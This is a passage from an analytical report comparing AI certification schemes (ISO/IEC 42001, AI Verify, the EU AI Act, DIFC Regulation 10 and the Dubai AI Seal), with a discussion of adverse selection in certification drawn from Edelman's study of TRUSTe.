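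The certifier is usually a commercial company that the applicant pays. To limit this conflict of interest, accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and impartial. For example, the British Standards Institution certified Dubai's residency and foreigners' affairs directorate under Dutch accreditation, according to Ali in *GDRFA Dubai becomes first UAE entity to secure AI governance certification*.

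Management-system certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits in between. Amtivo, a certification company, also requires clients to report changes in ownership or staffing levels without delay, so a client that lost its AI team halfway through the cycle would have to tell Amtivo. DCAI has not published such a requirement for seal holders.

### AI Verify

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software in 2023. The open-source version is a testing framework and does not issue certificates. It is based on 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and transparency.

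The recruitment-software company would run the technical tests on its own model, for instance to compare how often the model shortlists equally qualified men and women. It would also complete a checklist about its processes and keep documents to support its answers. The company could show the resulting report to customers or keep it private.

Singapore's scheme has no overall pass mark, and the authority does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. Companies can hire an outside tester but don't have to. A procurement officer may struggle to interpret the report without an engineer's help. But an engineer could use two reports to compare two products, which is impossible with two Dubai AI Seals.

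### The EU AI Act

The AI Act makes assessment a legal condition for selling high-risk AI in the European Union (EU). High-risk AI includes software that ranks job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. The provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

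Under the EU AI Act, providers of recruitment software carry out their own conformity assessments. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, handle some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside checks, such as lifts. Their certificates last up to four years for uses on the Act's own high-risk list and up to five for AI in regulated products. Providers must repeat the assessment if they substantially modify the system.

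None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), although Malik's guide, from September 2026, describes them as already in force. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

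### DIFC's Regulation 10

Dubai also has binding AI rules in one district, the DIFC. The DIFC has its own data protection law, and in September 2023 it added Regulation 10, which covers AI systems that process personal data. The regulation (DIFC, 2023) requires these systems to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable by design. Businesses must keep a register of how they use these systems, and people can file complaints to challenge the results.

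The regulation is stricter about high-risk processing. It bans commercial use of a system for this purpose unless the business meets four conditions:

- the data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements;
- the system complies with them;
- the system processes personal data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved;
- the business has appointed an autonomous systems officer to oversee it.

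The first condition, read literally, bans these uses until the commissioner has acted. Malik counts automated hiring decisions as high-risk, so the recruitment software may need a certificate. This is uncertain because the ban refers to only one of the four kinds of high-risk processing in DIFC's law: processing with new technology that materially increases the risk to people.

The certification system took more than two years to set up. The Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) reports that an advisory committee was still working on it in July 2024. Enforcement began in January 2026, according to Malik. That month, Taha (2026), in *AI Regulation In The DIFC*, expected guidance on the certification requirements later in the year. However, Waystone's earlier *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* had described a certification framework as already published.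 DIFC may have released the general procedure before the detailed requirements.

By September 2026, DIFC had accredited at least one certifier, Middle East Privacy. The company also supplies autonomous systems officers to clients, so unless a rule prevents it, it could certify a system that its own staff oversee. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary, says certifiers must demonstrate their independence but gives no details.

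DIFC may change its rules again. Its 30-day consultation on amendments closed on 18 July 2026, according to Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026). Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* (2026) explains that the amendments would add safety to the design principles and let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The seal would be an awkward fit for such recognition because it certifies companies, while Regulation 10 covers individual systems.

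### The schemes side by side

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Verify | EU AI Act (high-risk) | DIFC Regulation 10 (high-risk) | Dubai AI Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's AI management system | An AI system | An AI system | An AI system that processes personal data | A company |
| Assessor | Certification company, usually accredited | The company or a tester it hires | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | Certifier accredited by DIFC | DCAI |
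| Criteria | Published, for sale | Published, free | Published in the Act | Principles in the regulation, with further certification requirements | Headings published; weights and thresholds unpublished |
| Evidence | Policies, records, interviews | Test results, process checklist | Technical documentation, including test results | Risk assessments, register, proof of human oversight | Application form; other required evidence unpublished |
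| Duration | Normally three years, with yearly audits | No certificate | Until a substantial modification; notified-body certificates last up to four or five years | Not stated in the regulation | Unpublished |
| Legal effect | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition for sale in the EU from December 2027 or August 2028 | Condition for commercial use in DIFC | Voluntary, but DOF urges government entities to buy only from holders |

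The seal has the most gaps, but it is stricter than two of the other schemes in one respect, because companies cannot award it to themselves. A company can run AI Verify without any outsider looking at the results, and most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will assess themselves.

### DIFC's certificate and a Tier S seal

DIFC announced its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 17 November 2026, according to Emirates 24|7's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* (2026). Emarat Al Youm reported that the certificate covers using, producing and providing AI. It belongs to DIFC as an organisation, so it does not cover the banks in the district, and is separate from certification under Regulation 10.

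Suppose a bank is considering an AI tool from DIFC and another from IBM, which holds a Tier S seal. DIFC's certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing AI, with people responsible for risks and a procedure for dealing with problems. IBM's seal shows that DCAI recognised the company as a genuine AI supplier and ranked its contribution to Dubai's economy in the highest tier. Neither gives the tools' error rates, so the bank would have to ask both companies for them.

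The seal is more useful than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate against AI washing. An organisation can meet the ISO standard without selling any AI, as Dubai Police did, so the certificate is weak evidence that a supplier has a real AI product. The ISO certificate is more useful if the bank wants to know who will act when the tool starts making mistakes. A government entity following DOF's instruction would have less choice, because DOF named only the seal.

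### How a certificate can help buyers

Certification is useful when sellers know something important that buyers can't easily find out. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to AI and describes two problems for buyers: choosing a good supplier, and checking later that the supplier is keeping its promises.

Some qualities of an AI system become visible only over many cases. An employer that fills ten vacancies with the recruitment software can't tell whether it is biased against women, but an assessor with 10,000 results could. Other qualities, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the software before release, stay hidden however many cases the buyer sees. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes". One example was the automation rate at nate, the American shopping app. Customers saw their orders arrive but couldn't tell whether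 software or a person had typed in the details.

A certificate only helps with this if it is accurate. Cihon and colleagues recommend that qualified, independent assessors collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and that they reassess holders continuously. They also want applicants to lose enough by failing that they have a strong reason to meet the criteria. DCAI is separate from the companies it assesses, but it has not published whether it collects its own evidence or reassesses holders. Applicants lose little by failing, since the application is free and DCAI does not publish refusals.

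A certificate can also be accurate but not measure what a buyer needs to know. The seal's tiers measure economic contribution, so even if they were assigned perfectly, they would not help a hospital find safe software.

Some evidence suggests that certification works in other fields. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and greener companies may have been more likely to apply. ISO 14001 has published requirements and regular audits, so the evidence supports ISO/IEC 42001 more directly than it supports the seal.

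Strict schemes can have trouble attracting applicants. In 2020 Malta's government launched a certificate that covered a single AI system in a single use and required an accredited auditor to confirm the government's review. Nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote about it in 2021. Dubai received 325 applications for its seal in about three months.

### When weak companies seek certificates

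A lax certificate can be worse than useless if the least trustworthy companies are the most eager to get it. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman (2009) tested for it in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, which studied the seals that shops and other websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, while BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail.

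Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites and compared the issuers' membership lists with safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its automated systems gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages each address received. They also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

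| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine-certified | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but only three of them were untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance.

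TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that early, reputable members gave the seal a good name, which later members could exploit until users noticed. TRUSTe had little financial reason to stop them, because it charged members up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it refused. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

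TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. These claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site sent. One certified site, Maxmoolah, generated 485 emails a week from a single registration. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct were relying on something TRUSTe had not checked.

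### Applying the lesson to Dubai

To pass the test in Edelman's study, a seal must be more likely to be held by trustworthy companies than by untrustworthy ones. Suppose 100 companies in Dubai offer AI services and 80 of them are genuine. A buyer who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of choosing a genuine supplier.

| Who holds the seal | Chance that a holder is genuine |
|---|---|
| 60 of the 80 genuine companies and 4 of the 20 others | 94% |
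| All 100 companies | 80% |
| 30 of the 80 genuine companies and 12 of the 20 others | 71% |

The last row shows the TRUSTe problem, in which the best companies rely on their reputations and don't apply, while the others need the seal to look respectable. DOF's instruction makes this less likely in Dubai, because good companies also need the seal if they want government work. But the instruction also moves the scheme towards the middle row, where everyone applies and the seal is informative only if DCAI rejects weak applicants.

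There are other reasons to expect better results than TRUSTe's. DCAI charges nothing, so it does not lose a fee when it refuses a company. It also certifies something narrower than trustworthiness, since an engineer can check whether a company has a working AI product much faster than whether it will treat customers well for years. A ten-person startup that cannot afford an ISO audit can also apply for the seal.

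Some of TRUSTe's weaknesses could still recur. Buyers may read too much into the seal, especially when holders present it as proof of good security, as X0PA AI did. DIFC is stricter about such statements. According to Taha, businesses that misstate their certifications in notices to users may face investigation under Regulation 10. The seal's reputation could also weaken over time. Its first holders included IBM and e&, whose names give credibility to every later holder, including any that DCAI may have checked less carefully.

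No one has repeated Edelman's study in Dubai, so the seal's effect on AI washing is unknown. Repeating it would require a list of seal holders and an independent measure of which companies really supply AI.

### DCAI's independence

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence heads its seal page "Maximize the Business Opportunity for the AI Industry in Dubai". The centre can promote that industry and still assess companies honestly. If a Tier S company turned out to be another nate, it would embarrass the centre and damage Dubai's reputation as a place for serious AI companies, so a promoter that plans for the long term has good reason to be strict.

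In the short term its incentives are different. More holders make the industry look larger, and each refusal disappoints a company that Dubai may have worked to attract. A strict decision brings no immediate credit, because the public never hears about the companies DCAI turns away. Cihon and colleagues saw a similar risk in a planned Danish label for data security and ethics, where one organisation would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. The Danish organisation would also have depended on certification fees. DCAI charges no fees, but it too sets the criteria and decides who meets them.

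The other schemes also have conflicts of interest. ISO certifiers depend on fees from the companies they audit, and most EU providers will judge their own products. But outsiders can check their work. Accreditation bodies review ISO certifiers, and public authorities in EU countries can demand a provider's documentation and take a non-compliant system off the market. DCAI answers to the Dubai Future Foundation, which also exists to promote new technology, and neither has announced an outside review of decisions about the seal.
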